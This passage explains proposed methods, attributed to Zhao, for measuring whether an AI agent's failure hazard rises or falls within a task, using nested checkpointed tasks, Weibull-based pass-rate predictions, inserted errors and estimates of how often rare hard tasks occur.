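To find out whether the hazard changes during a task, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths and run it many times at each length. Zhao proposes nested tasks, in which each shorter version is the beginning of a longer one. For example, an agent could build software with checkpoints after one, two, four and eight hours of human work. Researchers would start each run from the same initial state and score everything up to each checkpoint.

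Suppose the agent passes the one-hour checkpoint of a task in 80% of runs. With a constant hazard, it should pass the two-hour checkpoint in 64%. A mildly falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.8) predicts 68%, and a strongly rising one (shape 2) predicts 41%. The strongly rising hazard would be obvious within a few dozen runs, but it would take more than 1,000 runs to distinguish the mildly falling hazard from a constant one. Researchers could pool results from many tasks if they compared each task only with its own shorter versions.

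Some researchers have varied the length of simple, repetitive jobs and found that errors can build up within a run. Nested tasks would extend this method to realistic work. Zhao suggests also inserting errors partway through a task. If agents that receive a flawed half-finished program fail much more often than those that receive a correct one, earlier mistakes are causing later ones. If both groups do equally badly in the second half, that part of the task is probably harder.

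The result would replace an assumption about the hazard within a task with a measurement. Calculating a 99% horizon would also require knowing how often unusually hard tasks occur, and the rarest of them matter most at 99%. Estimating their frequency would take a large sample of different tasks, such as the thousands of refund requests the retailer already receives each week.
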